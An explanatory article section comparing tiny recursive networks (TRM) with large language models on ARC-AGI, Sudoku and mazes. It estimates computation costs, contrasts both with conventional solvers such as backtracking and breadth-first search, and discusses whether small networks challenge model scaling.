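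Training on the task seems to matter more than TRM's design, at least on ARC-AGI. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer that writes its answers token by token. It learned from scratch on the public tasks' demonstrations, with a learned vector for each puzzle, much as TRM's developers do. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM. A small network can therefore beat the language models of early 2025 on ARC-AGI-1 without TRM's design, if it trains on the tasks themselves.

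Some networks do poorly on mazes even after training on them, as the 175-million-parameter transformer cited in the HRM paper showed. TRM's design evidently contributes something to its maze results, but only comparisons with other networks trained on the same mazes can show how much. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* makes this kind of comparison. It leaves leading language models out of its main comparison because their training data, computing budgets and supporting software are too different, and uses their scores only as a guide to how hard a benchmark is.

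### Parameters and computation

Qwen3.6-27B has about 5,400 times as many parameters as TRM's Sudoku network. That ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because TRM uses every weight hundreds of times. As a rough estimate, each of its 5 million weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for each of 97 positions, in each of 336 network applications:

5,000,000 × 97 × 336 × 2 ≈ 330 billion operations

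A language model of this type needs about 54 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. Writing 81 digits, at one token each, would take about 4.4 trillion operations, not counting the prompt. That is only 13 times as many as TRM needs. If the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 1,700 times as many as TRM.

By the same estimate, TRM's whole Sudoku training, including the gradient calculations, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The language model would use as many to reason about 3,000 puzzles at 10,000 tokens each. Someone choosing between the two to solve many thousands of Sudokus would therefore use much less computation by training TRM. Training the language model took vastly more computation, but that training also supports everything else the model does.

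ARC-AGI is much less favourable to TRM because TRM has to train on every new set of tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ARC-AGI runs took about 288 GPU-hours on H100s. Frieder's contest entry had 12 hours on four L4s, or 48 GPU-hours, and an L4 is much slower than an H100. Those 48 hours don't include training and compressing the language model before the contest, but once a capable language model exists, applying it to new ARC-AGI tasks can take less computation than training TRM on them.

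### Solvers that need no training

For Sudoku and mazes, the best solver is neither kind of model. A conventional program can solve every valid Sudoku with a procedure about this long:

```
solve(grid):
    fill in forced cells one at a time until none is left
    if a blank cell has no possible digit: return failure
    if no cell is blank: return grid
    choose the blank cell with the fewest possible digits
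    for each possible digit:
        result = solve(copy of grid with that digit added)
        if result is not failure: return result
    return failure
```

The program rules out a digit only when it leads to a contradiction, so it can't miss the solution. TRM solves 87.4% of the 423,000 test puzzles, which leaves about 53,000 unsolved. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites Tdoku, a fast conventional Sudoku solver and generator, as one of the sources of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark.

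Mazes are even easier. Breadth-first search, the cell-marking method described earlier, guarantees a shortest route. In a 30×30 maze it needs at most 3,600 checks, because it looks at the four neighbours of each cell no more than once. TRM's attention version performs about 3 trillion operations on each maze of this size and gets 15% of the mazes wrong. A program can also simulate the Game of Life exactly by applying its rule, and can find missing arithmetic operations by trying at most 16,384 combinations.

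The networks' results are still interesting because TRM has to infer the rules of Sudoku from solved examples, whereas a programmer who writes a solver already knows them. But it's a mistake to present TRM as an efficient way to solve Sudokus.

No short program is known to solve all ARC-AGI tasks, but conventional search can solve some. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs, using pattern detectors to suggest promising ones. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. On the same set, TRM scored 7.8%, and the recursive model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues solved 14 tasks. The detectors contain human knowledge about grids and objects, but TRM's developers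 also build in such knowledge when they rotate and recolour the tasks.

### Are the results a challenge to scale?

Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks relying on giant models for hard tasks is a trap, and there is good evidence for a limited version of this claim. With 1,000 solved examples and one GPU, a researcher can train a network in a day and a half to solve most Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Three well-known language models had solved none, but their failure did not mean that the task needed an even larger model.

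High puzzle scores don't show that tiny networks can replace large models. The short program above scores higher on Sudoku than TRM or any language model, but that doesn't make it more generally capable. TRM learns one task at a time, from many examples in a fixed format. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tried once to train a single network on four kinds of puzzle, with little success before the run stopped early. A language model can at least attempt a new task from a description, and by 2026 the best ones could solve most ARC-AGI-2 tasks without any training on their demonstrations.

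Those later scores don't prove that sheer size was the answer either. Frieder attributes the contest result to many complementary choices in design, training and inference, and part of the work was making the language model smaller. The leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, so we can't tell how much of the rise from under 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 came from more parameters. Longer reasoning and better training may have contributed as much. But the progress came from general language models, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's argument would be stronger if small recursive networks had kept pace.

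### Recursive networks as tools

Shakhvalieva and colleagues propose, but don't test, a way to combine small recursive networks with large language models. A language model could handle the conversation and call a recursive network for narrow problems that the network has learned to solve. This would make up for the language model's weakness at long, exact calculations while keeping its general ability, which the network lacks.

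Sudoku and mazes are poor candidates for this, because the language model could call or write a conventional solver instead. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a sandbox while it played ARC-AGI-3. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It needed no solved examples of the game.

A trained recursive network would be more useful for a problem that comes up often, has plenty of solved examples and has no known fast algorithm. Someone would still have to make sure that the language model uses the network only on suitable inputs. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' arithmetic network, for example, is much less accurate outside the range of results it trained on, and the language model might not detect when a problem falls outside that range.

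The language model would also need to detect wrong answers. On Sudoku, TRM's halting head flags nearly all of them, and the language model could check a finished grid itself. When answers are hard to check, it would have to depend on the network's own estimate, which may be much less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.
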